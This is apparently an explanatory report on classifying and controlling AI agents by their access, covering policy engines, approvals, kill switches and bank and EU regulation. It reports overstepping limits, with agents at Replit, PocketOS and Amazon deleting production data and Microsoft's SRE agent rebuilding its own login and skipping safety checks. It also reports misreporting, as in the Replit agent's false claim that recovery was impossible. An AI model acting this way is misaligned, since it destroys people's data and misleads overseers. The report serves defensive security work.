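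According to Anthropic's *Access bundle*, Claude's memory notes from a private channel stay in that channel's store, while notes from public channels are available across the workspace. A note about how one team defines "last year" could therefore reach another team if Claude made it in a public channel.

Anthropic also says that shared channels use no personal credentials and so cannot expose anyone's private documents. That may be out of date, because *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, reports that since September 2026 users' own connections have also worked for requests they make in a channel. An organisation that relies on the earlier assurance should check its settings.

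Google's design costs more to run and suits departments that rarely need each other's data. Anthropic's suits teams whose questions involve several systems, but it depends on administrators keeping each channel's access narrow. Anthropic's advice on how much access to grant is mixed. Clinton recommends the narrowest access that still completes the task, while the Claude Tag article observes that the teams that benefit most grant generous access from the start. Both companies sell the products they describe, and neither publishes figures on how often data crosses its boundaries.

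### Version 2 with the controls in place

Version 2 only reads, but it needs all five controls:

| Control | Failure it prevents | Setting for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Another team borrows the key, and nobody can tell whose agent read a contract | A read-only account that no other agent uses |
| Requester's rights | A colleague who cannot open a contract gets a summary of it | The document store and ticket system check the colleague's permissions on every search |
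| Tenant separation | A question from one subsidiary brings up another's prices | Separate search indexes and memory for each subsidiary |
| Rate limits | A looping agent makes the ticket system unusable | 100 searches a minute, within a total for all agents |
| Attributable logs | The owner cannot find out who received a leaked contract | Each entry names the colleague, the agent and the documents |

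The second row requires the biggest change, because version 2 currently searches with its own keys. Some older document stores cannot accept a second identity, so for those the accounts team can restrict the agent to documents that all of its users may open. The agent will answer fewer questions, but it cannot give anyone a document they aren't allowed to see.

Saved answers can undo this work. Suppose version 2 saves its answers for reuse, and the head of accounts payable asks about a contract. The saved answer contains the contract's terms but not its access rules. A junior colleague who asks the same question can then get the terms from memory, without a request going to the document store, which could have refused it. Version 2 should keep separate memory for each user, or save only a link and reopen the document each time.

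The logs need protection too, because they may contain the questions and answers. Clinton notes that one of Anthropic's products includes the text of users' prompts in its monitoring data by default. If every engineer can search version 2's logs, they can all read about the contracts.

The team can test most of this with two accounts, only one of which is allowed to open a certain contract. It should ask about the contract from the permitted account first, then from the other. In the reverse order, the memory would still be empty when the other account asked, and the test would miss a leak through saved answers.

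## Privileged and cross-system production use

Version 3 of the invoice agent works on live finance systems, where it can change a supplier's bank details and release a payment. Either permission alone would put it in the highest tier. In this tier, a single action can send money to a thief or delete records a business depends on, and the damage may be irreversible. The controls therefore have to stop a harmful action before it takes effect, even when the agent is wrong or somebody is manipulating it.

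### Control over identities

Some deployments belong in the highest tier although they never touch money or customer records. Microsoft's older tier model for administrator accounts shows why. Microsoft wrote it for companies that use Active Directory, its directory of staff accounts, computers and permissions. The lowest number has the most power:

- Tier 0 contains the directory, the servers that run it and every account that can administer them.
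- Tier 1 contains the company's other servers and its business applications.
- Tier 2 contains staff laptops and desktops.

Someone who controls the directory can reset any password or add any account to any group. They can use this to get into the payroll system without any permission in it, so Tier 0 access counts as control over every system that uses the directory for logins. Any system that can control a Tier 0 system is also in Tier 0. This includes a backup server with a copy of the directory, because anyone who can read the copy can attack the passwords in it. Microsoft has since replaced this model with a broader one that covers cloud services but still gives top priority to control over identities.

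An agent that resets passwords for an IT help desk has the same kind of power. If it can reset the finance director's password, it can sign in as her and approve a payment. Dayos, the automation company in Singapore's case study, puts password resets in its lowest tier. That is reasonable only if the login service limits the agent to the account of the person asking and refuses to reset administrators' accounts. Otherwise, the agent belongs in the highest tier with version 3. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, since an agent that can do so has no fixed tier.

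### One payment by version 3

Suppose an invoice for $4,200 arrives from a regular packaging supplier. It matches an open purchase order but lists a new bank account for payment. The invoice may be genuine, or a thief may have copied a real one and changed the account number. Version 3 reads the invoice and prepares to pay it.

The agent first needs a credential. OpenAI describes a design in which each task gets a token that records who requested the work, which agent is doing it and why. The agent's software exchanges the token for a short-lived credential that covers one action on one system. Here, the payment system would accept the credential for a few minutes and for this invoice only. Microsoft, in an account of running its own agent on live cloud systems for a year, goes further and keeps real credentials away from the agent. The agent gets a placeholder that works for a single request,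 and a proxy outside the agent's machine checks the destination and the operation before swapping in the real credential. An agent that searches its machine for keys, as the one at PocketOS did, should then find nothing it can use. But neither design helps with the packaging invoice, because the credential exists to pay supplier invoices and this looks like one.

When the agent asks to release the payment, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to allow it. Security specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services describe denying tool calls by default as the most critical pattern for securing agents, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance. The engine blocks any call that no rule permits and checks the others for what they would touch and what would happen if they went wrong. This works even when somebody has manipulated the model, because the engine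 does not rely on the model's judgement.

The company might allow a payment only if the supplier is on its approved list, the amount matches an open purchase order and nobody has already paid the invoice. That rule would block the subscription renewal in OpenAI's example, which has no purchase order. But it would allow the packaging invoice even if version 3 had just changed the account number on the supplier's record, because the payment would still meet all three conditions. The rule therefore needs another condition, such as a person's approval for any payment to a recently changed account. The engine also checks only the calls that go through it. Microsoft found that its agent could carry out an action blocked in one tool by using a different channel.

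The payment system then applies its own limits, say $5,000 for each payment and $20,000 a day. OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and a limit in the payment system covers every route the agent could use to pay. But it doesn't stop fraud that stays under the limit. If the accounts team compares payments with bank statements once a week, a thief could take $100,000 over five working days before anyone checked. Daily checks would cut that to about $20,000, so the frequency of the checks matters as much as the limit.

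The payment waits for a person to approve it because the bank account is new. The agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. OpenAI wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, since reviewers learn little from a familiar service's name. Here, the payment system should show the old and new account numbers side by side. The approver should then phone the supplier on the number already on file, because a fraudulent invoice may list the thief's phone number.

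This is the first control that can expose the fake invoice, and it works only if the approver makes the call. An approver with a long queue may stop checking, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent might also edit the payment after approval. To prevent that, the approval should cover an exact amount and account number, and any change should cancel it.

The company also needs a log that the agent cannot alter. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs and having a person review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, what the agent did and where, who approved it and what changed. A log doesn't stop a payment, though, and if the approver skipped the phone call, the entry for the packaging invoice looks like any other. Somebody has to compare the entry with outside evidence, such as a complaint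 from the real supplier.

Software that looks for unusual behaviour may not help at first either. The SANS and Amazon guidance calls for at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before a team tunes its detection rules, and Help Net Security points out that the highest-risk agents are running during that month. The company could require approval for every payment until the month is over.

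Suppose the real supplier calls two days later to ask where its money is. The team now has to stop the agent and revoke its access, which OpenAI treats as separate operations. Stopping a task may leave another service holding a valid token, while revoking a credential doesn't halt work already under way. Version 3 may also have queued payments inside the payment system, so the team needs a way to freeze that queue. The SANS and Amazon specialists recommend acting on four layers at once:

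- revoke credentials and suspend sessions
- block outbound traffic
- disable the agent's tools and freeze its state
- restrict access to data and increase logging

They would also let software suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. OpenAI is more cautious and would limit automatic responses to actions that people have approved in advance and whose effects are well bounded. Freezing version 3's payment queue could meet both standards, because it is easy to reverse and a late payment usually costs less than a stolen one. Whether the $4,200 can be recovered now depends on the bank.

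### Replit, PocketOS and Kiro

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent could write to the live database because Replit apps used one database for both development and live data, which the SaaStr team had not realised. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent made changes anyway, and after some of its queries returned no results, it deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

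SaaStr does not say how long the deletion took. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version, but he tried anyway and recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Someone who believed the agent's false answer might have given up on data that still existed. Recovery instructions should therefore come from documentation or the provider, never from the agent that caused the damage.

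Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion on 20 July and promised to separate the development and production databases automatically, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. The agent can still read production data through a read-only copy. It can also affect production indirectly, because Replit applies changes in the development database's structure to production when the user publishes the app. If the agent deletes a table in development and the user publishes without noticing, production could lose the table too. The user's decision to publish is an independent approval only if the user can see what publishing will delete.

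In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single request. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had used the most capable model available and had written safety rules into the project. Cursor's own instructions also prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that such instructions are only advice and that the systems the agent acts on have to enforce the limits. The SANS and Amazon specialists reach the same conclusion.

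PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. The deletion happened on a Friday, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that PocketOS later got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

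Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about two of the causes. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process did not make it obvious which one to choose. The tokens he lists support him on environments, since a project token can be limited to a single environment. But the account, workspace and project tokens he describes are limited only in where they work, not in what they can do there. Crane wanted a token that could only change web domains, and none of those three can be limited that way.

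They also differ on backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, writes that deleting a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab answers that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. A customer could not have relied on either kind of backup at the time. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS did recover its data, but an assessor should not count a recovery that the provider has not promised.

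Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay for API deletions on 1 May. The delay lets people undo a deletion if they notice it in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the loss becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens. Following the SANS and Amazon guidance would also add backups that nobody can alter, stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach them.

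The third case is more disputed. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, about a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in mid-December 2025. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

Amazon blames the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company calls the Financial Times' claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool,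 Amazon Confirms* adds that the region was in mainland China and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and neither side reports lost data. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company's explanation that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon presents this as a reason not to blame AI, but if the Financial Times is right, the permissions and the AI both contributed, since the role allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. The role determines the tier, and this one put the deployment in the highest, whether or not anyone had noticed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

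### Proposing a change without making it

The coding agent in OpenAI's bug-fixing example can read production code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that people can review. It cannot merge the change into the main code or release it.

If hidden instructions in the code mislead the agent, the repository's rules should block any unsafe change. The agent may still waste time or propose a harmful change, but the proposal does no damage until a person or an automated process accepts it.

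This protection has two weak points. A reviewer may miss a fault, especially in a long change that mostly looks correct. The tests can also be dangerous because they run the agent's code before anyone has reviewed it, often in a pipeline that holds production credentials. The organisation should therefore run tests for unreviewed changes without live credentials.

The same arrangement only partly suits version 3. The agent could prepare payments for a person to release, so that it could not make them itself. But the reviewer has to catch any error before releasing a payment, because the company may never recover the money. A software team can usually reverse a bad change even after merging it.

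### A year of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in live cloud systems. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft describes four failures that led it to redesign the agent, none of which involved an attacker:

| What the agent did | What allowed it | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|---|
| When its access token expired, it rebuilt the login process from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens | The agent could read the software that controlled it | The agent's code now runs in a separate virtual machine, and real credentials stay outside |
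| It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a screenshot to a free website that extracts text | The network let the request out | The network blocks outbound traffic by default |
| It came across a customer's credential in some code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, along with a reminder that the credential was off limits | The credential reached the model as ordinary text | Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them |
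| It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and it shut the machine down anyway because a past case looked similar | The action took a route that the approval policy did not cover | Every change now needs human approval |

The screenshot was a test image, so no customer data leaked. But the website could just as easily have received a customer's image, because the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt.

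The virtual machine shutdown is the most useful case for this tier because better credentials would not have prevented it. The agent had permission to shut machines down and used it on the wrong evidence. The five checks were instructions to the agent, and nothing outside it confirmed that it had finished them. If the shutdown command had required a valid result from each check, the missing results would have blocked it.

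Under Microsoft's current rule, the agent can read without approval, changes wait for a person, and the platform blocks deletions. Microsoft considers this safe but crude, since restarting a disposable test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical server. It is building a separate guard that scores each action on the operation, the target, and whether the evidence for acting is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions with good evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait for a person.

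Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design. A list of permitted commands is easy to enforce, but judging whether evidence is good enough may require a model, which can also be wrong. OpenAI's distinction between enforced controls and advisory checks is useful here. A reviewing model can recommend escalation, but it should not be the only protection against actions that must never happen automatically. Microsoft's block on deletions should therefore stay in place even if the guard works well.

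The agent also serves many people with different permissions. Microsoft sets up the tools, memory and credentials for each session according to the role of the person asking. The environment can reduce that person's authority, but the agent can never extend it. If the company applied the same rule to version 3, a junior clerk could ask about a payment but could not get the agent to release one.

Microsoft found some gaps only once the agent was in use. Besides the second route to a blocked action, it found that a connected tool server could expand what it offered after approval, and nothing in the protocol revealed the change. Microsoft says it has closed both gaps and expects to find others. It doesn't report how many actions the agent has taken, how often reviewers rejected one or how much time the agent saved. Its account is therefore good evidence of how such an agent fails, but not of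 how often it fails or whether it is worth using.

### Whether to open the highest tier at all

The six cyber agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks would rule out every deployment in this tier. They cite immature standards, gaps in security tools and tests whose results can change with small differences in wording. But they also recommend starting with low-risk tasks and expanding access in phases, and their guidance includes controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval and credentials issued just before use, which would be unnecessary if agents never took such actions. Reading the restriction as temporary best reconciles these passages, and the agencies urge organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, testing methods and standards mature.

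Microsoft argues that the authority an agent needs to be useful also makes it risky, but that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system by hand. It would keep human review for irreversible, high-consequence actions and use outside controls to make a larger class of actions safe enough to run without that review.

The PocketOS deletion shows that limiting agents to low-risk tasks, as the agencies advise, is not enough. PocketOS gave its agent a routine job in a staging environment, which most reviewers would have called low-risk. The agent's access made the damage possible, so a company that restricted its agents to low-risk tasks but left powerful tokens on its machines could suffer the same loss. Following the agencies' separate warning against broad access would have prevented the deletion.

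None of the three deletions shows whether a well-controlled agent is safe enough, because nothing independent of the agent and its user stopped any of them. Azure SRE Agent is a better test. It supports the agencies' position in one respect, since Microsoft has deep experience of cloud security and its agent still shut down a machine without completing its safety checks. Microsoft then required approval for every change, which brought its practice much closer to the agencies' position than its argument suggests. The main remaining difference is that its agent reads production data on its own, which can include customers' secrets. Microsoft also sells the agent, and its case for going further relies on a guard it has not finished. The agencies have no failure rates either, and their scenarios are hypothetical.

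On this evidence, an organisation has good reason to let an agent investigate live systems and propose changes, if it limits what the agent can read and where the agent can send data. The evidence for letting an agent make irreversible changes on its own is weak. Rules in some sectors narrow the choice further.

Much of the agent's benefit may not require this authority. The agencies suggest considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, and the invoice agent's work is a good candidate. Conventional software struggles to read untidy invoices but can easily pay one that matches a purchase order. Version 3 could read each invoice and fill in a payment request, and conventional software could pay the requests that match both a purchase order and the bank account on file. A person would handle the rest, including the packaging invoice with its new account number. The agent would no longer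 need permission to edit supplier records or release payments.

That division works less well for a server that fails at three in the morning, when waiting for a person also causes harm. In that case, the organisation could let the agent restart one server in a group that has spares, if the platform itself confirms that the others are working. The agent should still have no permission to delete the server or change who can log in to it.

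## How regulation and critical infrastructure raise a tier

Security teams classify a deployment by what it can reach and change, but AI laws mostly classify it by its purpose and the people its output affects. The same deployment can therefore get two very different labels.

A security team would put a system that reads job applications and ranks the applicants in the middle tier, because it changes no records and sends nothing outside the company. Under the EU AI Act, the same system is high-risk, because a bad ranking can keep somebody from getting a job. An agent that installs security patches across a power company's network belongs in the security team's highest tier, because it has administrator rights on hundreds of machines, but the Act probably does not make it high-risk. Stanford's criteria, which combine the type of data with what an agent may do, fall between the security team's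 method and the Act's.

An organisation needs both labels because they concern different harms. Controls against an attacker with an administrator's key, such as blocking network traffic, do not protect an applicant from being ranked unfairly by the system, which calls for other controls such as bias tests.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control.

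A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts CVs to a standard format might qualify for this exception. The exception never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. A system that ranks applicants is profiling them, so it stays high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision.

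Annex III also covers critical infrastructure, but only safety components used in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. There is a good case that the patching agent falls under that exclusion, although a faulty patch could shut down the computers that control the grid. The case would be weaker if the company also let the agent adjust equipment.

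High-risk status brings one set of duties for the provider, which develops the system, and another for the deployer, which uses it:

- The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. It also has to assess the system against these requirements before putting it on the market.
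- The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

A company that builds a ranking system for its own use has both sets of duties. Most of these duties concern the quality of the system's decisions and whether people can check those decisions. The Act requires cybersecurity but sets no rules on outbound traffic or credential lifetimes, so the ranking system still needs the middle tier's controls.

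The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay does not affect laws on discrimination and data protection, which already cover hiring. A company that expects to be using its ranking system in December 2027 should record the high-risk label now, because years later it is hard to reconstruct where the training data came from.

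### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

The White House budget office's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* sets minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, this single category replaced the Biden administration's separate categories for systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety.

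Under the definition quoted in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These interests include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to jobs, housing and credit (ML Strategies, 2025). The definition also covers critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, monitor it and keep it under human oversight.

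The high-impact label depends heavily on what counts as a principal basis. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that an output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. A ranking of applicants could therefore be high-impact in an office where managers interview the top five without reading further, but not in one where they read every file. Under EU law, the system would be high-risk in both offices.

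The US test is more sensitive to what happens in practice, but the label can change even if the software stays the same. If a busy manager stops reading the files, the ranking becomes the principal basis for the decision, and nobody may notice. An agency that relies on human review to avoid the label should at least check how often reviewers depart from the ranking.

The two systems can also classify the patching agent differently. In a federal agency, it could be high-impact if its decisions had a significant effect on critical infrastructure. The definition of high-impact has no general exclusion for cybersecurity tools.

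Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in new official documents. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order leaves existing documents unchanged, so "high-impact AI" remains the category.

### The proposed authority ladder

A proposal published in an opinion piece, FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, would classify federal AI by access instead. Its author, the behavioural scientist Gleb Tsipursky, runs a company that helps organisations adopt AI. The ladder is commentary and no agency is bound by it. It has three levels:

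| Level | What the AI may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information and propose outputs for a person to act on | Ordinary checks on data, privacy and accuracy, with human review |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, least privilege, full logs, approval thresholds |
| Consequential | Run code in production, alter important records or make decisions with legal or financial effects, among others | Independent evaluation, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast revocation, tested incident response |

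Tsipursky would also require every agentic system to come with an "authority statement" that lists its credentials, network reach, data access and the actions it can take without approval. The statement would resemble the inventory entry for version 2 of the invoice agent, and if vendors had to supply it, each agency would not have to compile its own.

The ladder would fill a gap in the high-impact test, which does not cover credentials or network reach. But under the ladder, a system that only advises a manager by ranking applicants would get the lightest controls, even where OMB's definition makes it high-impact. The ladder therefore works better as an addition to the high-impact label than as a replacement for it.

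### AI that runs physical equipment

Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and ventilation. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) summarises its four principles: operators should understand the particular risks of AI in these systems, assess the business case and protect the data, set up governance and assurance, and build in safety and security practices. The association suggests that hospitals apply them to energy control, heating and ventilation, and life-safety systems.

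These principles are too general to assign a tier, but two of the risks that CISA names, drifting process models and bypassed safety processes, help explain why these deployments need a high one. Suppose a hospital lets an agent adjust the ventilation in its operating theatres to save energy. Over a year the filters clog and the fans wear, so the agent's predictions about airflow become less accurate. An access review would not reveal this drift, because nobody has changed the agent's model or permissions.

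The agent might also meet its target by removing a protection, such as turning off an alarm that uses a lot of energy by forcing the fans to full speed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a similar example, in which an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots.

Any agent that can change equipment on which people's safety depends belongs in the highest tier, because a backup can restore a deleted database but can't undo harm to people, such as an infection. An agent that only recommends settings for such equipment needs at least the middle tier. If operators accept nearly every recommendation, it should be treated like an agent that changes the settings itself.

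Stopping an agent is also harder here. The accounts team can freeze version 3's payments for a day with little disruption, but an operating theatre needs ventilation throughout an operation. The hospital therefore needs a conventional controller that takes over immediately, and staff who have practised switching to it. Cyber Compliance Watch notes that the principles include bringing AI into incident response plans.

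The best protection is a limit that the agent cannot alter, like the payment system's cap on version 3. If the ventilation unit itself enforces a minimum airflow, the worst the agent can cause is a high energy bill or a cold room.

### What bank supervisors expect

US banks used a 2011 letter called SR 11-7 as their main guidance on models until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve published the new version as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same text under the title *Model Risk Management* (2026).

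SR 26-2 is also based on use. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by the size of the portfolio the model affects. A credit model that cannot change any records may be highly material if the bank relies on its estimates to lend billions of dollars. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but supervisors can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

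A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to choose suitable controls for those systems through their own risk management. The document therefore gives detailed guidance for a traditional credit model but none for an agent that pays invoices.

Supervisors have since begun to fill that gap. In October 2026, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three agencies were asking banks how they limit AI agents, approve and audit their actions, and shut them down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Its title follows the executive order's terminology, but the framework covers ordinary generative and agentic AI.

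The OCC's framework is closer to a security team's view than the EU Act or SR 26-2 is. It would base controls on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank may consider, including reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity, the scope of permissions and links with other systems.

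The OCC's AI framework has four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) says Tier 4 covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and a possible customer or financial impact. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* adds that the tiers have no scoring formula or fixed controls. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it, but examiners will probably ask a bank to explain why it gave a payment agent light controls.

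Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that an examiner may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This standard goes further than most technical schemes. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example would fail it even if the company was glad to have the subscription. The OCC also suggests stating the purpose in testable terms. "Handles invoices" is too vague, but "pays invoices that match an open purchase order" can become a rule in the payment system.

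The OCC suggests that banks document and test how they would detect, contain and suspend a consequential agent, and how they would continue the work without it. This is part of operational resilience, a bank's ability to keep working through a failure. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has legally required banks since January 2025 to manage technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of technology suppliers. The duties are heavier where a supplier supports a "critical or important" function, so the law classifies by the business process at stake.

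US regulators also pay some attention to environment. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another of the three agencies, has asked for comments on its technology examinations. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from controlled experiments, and recognises that banks may need room to test tools before the tools enter "critical production environments". A bank that can prove its tests are isolated has good evidence that they are controlled experiments.

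None of these schemes deals well with a risk that many banks share. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula that banks use for credit losses. In the original, expected loss is the probability of default, times the share lost, times the amount owed. For an agent they use

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{harmful action}) \times \text{severity} \times \text{blast radius}$$

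Here the blast radius measures how far the harm spreads, with severity counted separately. The formula suits a single agent. But if a hundred banks build agents on one model, the same fault can affect all of them at once, and adding more agents does not diversify the risk. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, conclude that banks need to limit their shared dependence on any one model. Their numbers are only illustrative, but the point matters for tiering because the shared weakness would not show up even if every bank tiered its own agents correctly.

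### The three zones of FSI-AgentGov

FSI-AgentGov is a governance framework for AI agents in financial firms, built around Microsoft's products. It comes from a GitHub account named "judeper", not from a regulator. The May 2026 version of its guide, *Zones and Tiers*, divides agents into three zones and uses "tier" to mean the stages of development, test and production.

| | Zone 1: Personal | Zone 2: Team | Zone 3: Enterprise |
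|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The user's own Microsoft 365 data | Internal business data | Customer or regulated data |
| Approval | None | Manager | Governance committee and legal team |
| Human oversight | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Time to set up | 1–2 days | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 weeks |

The zones resemble the three settings used for the invoice agent, but Zone 1 is not isolated. An agent there can read its user's real mailbox, which may contain customers' letters, passwords and hidden instructions from strangers, so it starts in the middle setting under the access-based definitions.

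A scorecard gives an agent 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six factors: data sensitivity, number of users, business impact, external access, regulatory scope and data sources. None of them measures whether the agent can read or write. A total of 7 or more puts the agent in Zone 3. Version 3 of the invoice agent would score about 7, with 2 points each for business impact and its use of financial systems, 1 each for internal data, a small team of users and internal access, and 0 for regulatory scope. If only one clerk used it, the score would fall to 6 and the agent would drop to Zone 2, even though it could still release the same payments.

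Automatic triggers prevent the worst results by putting certain agents in Zone 3 whatever their scores. They apply to any agent that handles financial transaction data, makes lending decisions or reads customers' personal information. The transaction data trigger keeps version 3 in Zone 3. It may also move version 2 there, since invoices are arguably transaction data, although version 2 only reads them.

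The framework also needs checking against the law. It lists SR 26-2 and its OCC counterpart among the rules for Zone 3 agents, but that guidance excludes agentic AI. The framework's summary tables set a ten-year retention period for audit records. Its detailed text cites rules that require only three to six years, and includes an instruction under which firms should record any longer period as their own policy. A bank that copied the tables could mistake the cautious ten-year period for a legal requirement.

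### Combining the labels

Combining the schemes by taking the highest label and applying all of its controls would give the ranking system containment designed for a payment agent, even though the system cannot make payments. It would still lack the bias tests that the applicants need.

Keeping the legal and technical labels separate and comparing them one control at a time works better. For each control, the organisation writes down what each label requires and applies the stricter version. The ranking system then gets middle-tier network limits and the EU's high-risk rules on data quality and oversight. The patching agent gets the highest tier's credential and approval controls but doesn't need a study of its effects on job applicants.

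Sometimes two requirements conflict and neither is stricter. Keeping logs longer helps an investigator, but data protection law may require the organisation to delete personal details it no longer needs. In that case, it can keep the record of the action for the full period and remove names and message text earlier. A lawyer needs to decide how to resolve such conflicts, and the inventory entry should record the decision.

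### Version 3 at a bank

Suppose a US national bank with a subsidiary in Ireland uses version 3 to pay suppliers in both countries. The agent gets these labels:

| Scheme | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical tiers | Highest | It edits supplier records and releases payments |
| EU AI Act | Not high-risk | Paying suppliers is not a listed use |
| SR 26-2 | Out of scope | It is agentic AI |
| OCC framework | Probably Tier 1 | It has financial impact and significant autonomy |
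| FSI-AgentGov, if the bank adopts it | Zone 3 | It handles transaction data |
| US high-impact AI | Does not apply | The bank is not a federal agency |

Version 3 is already in the highest technical tier, so regulation cannot raise it further. The bank's supervisors do add to some of the controls:

| Control | From the technical tier | From financial rules and guidance | What the bank applies |
|---|---|---|---|
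| Changed bank account | A person approves the payment and phones the supplier | More direct human oversight for serious consequences | The technical rule, which is more specific |
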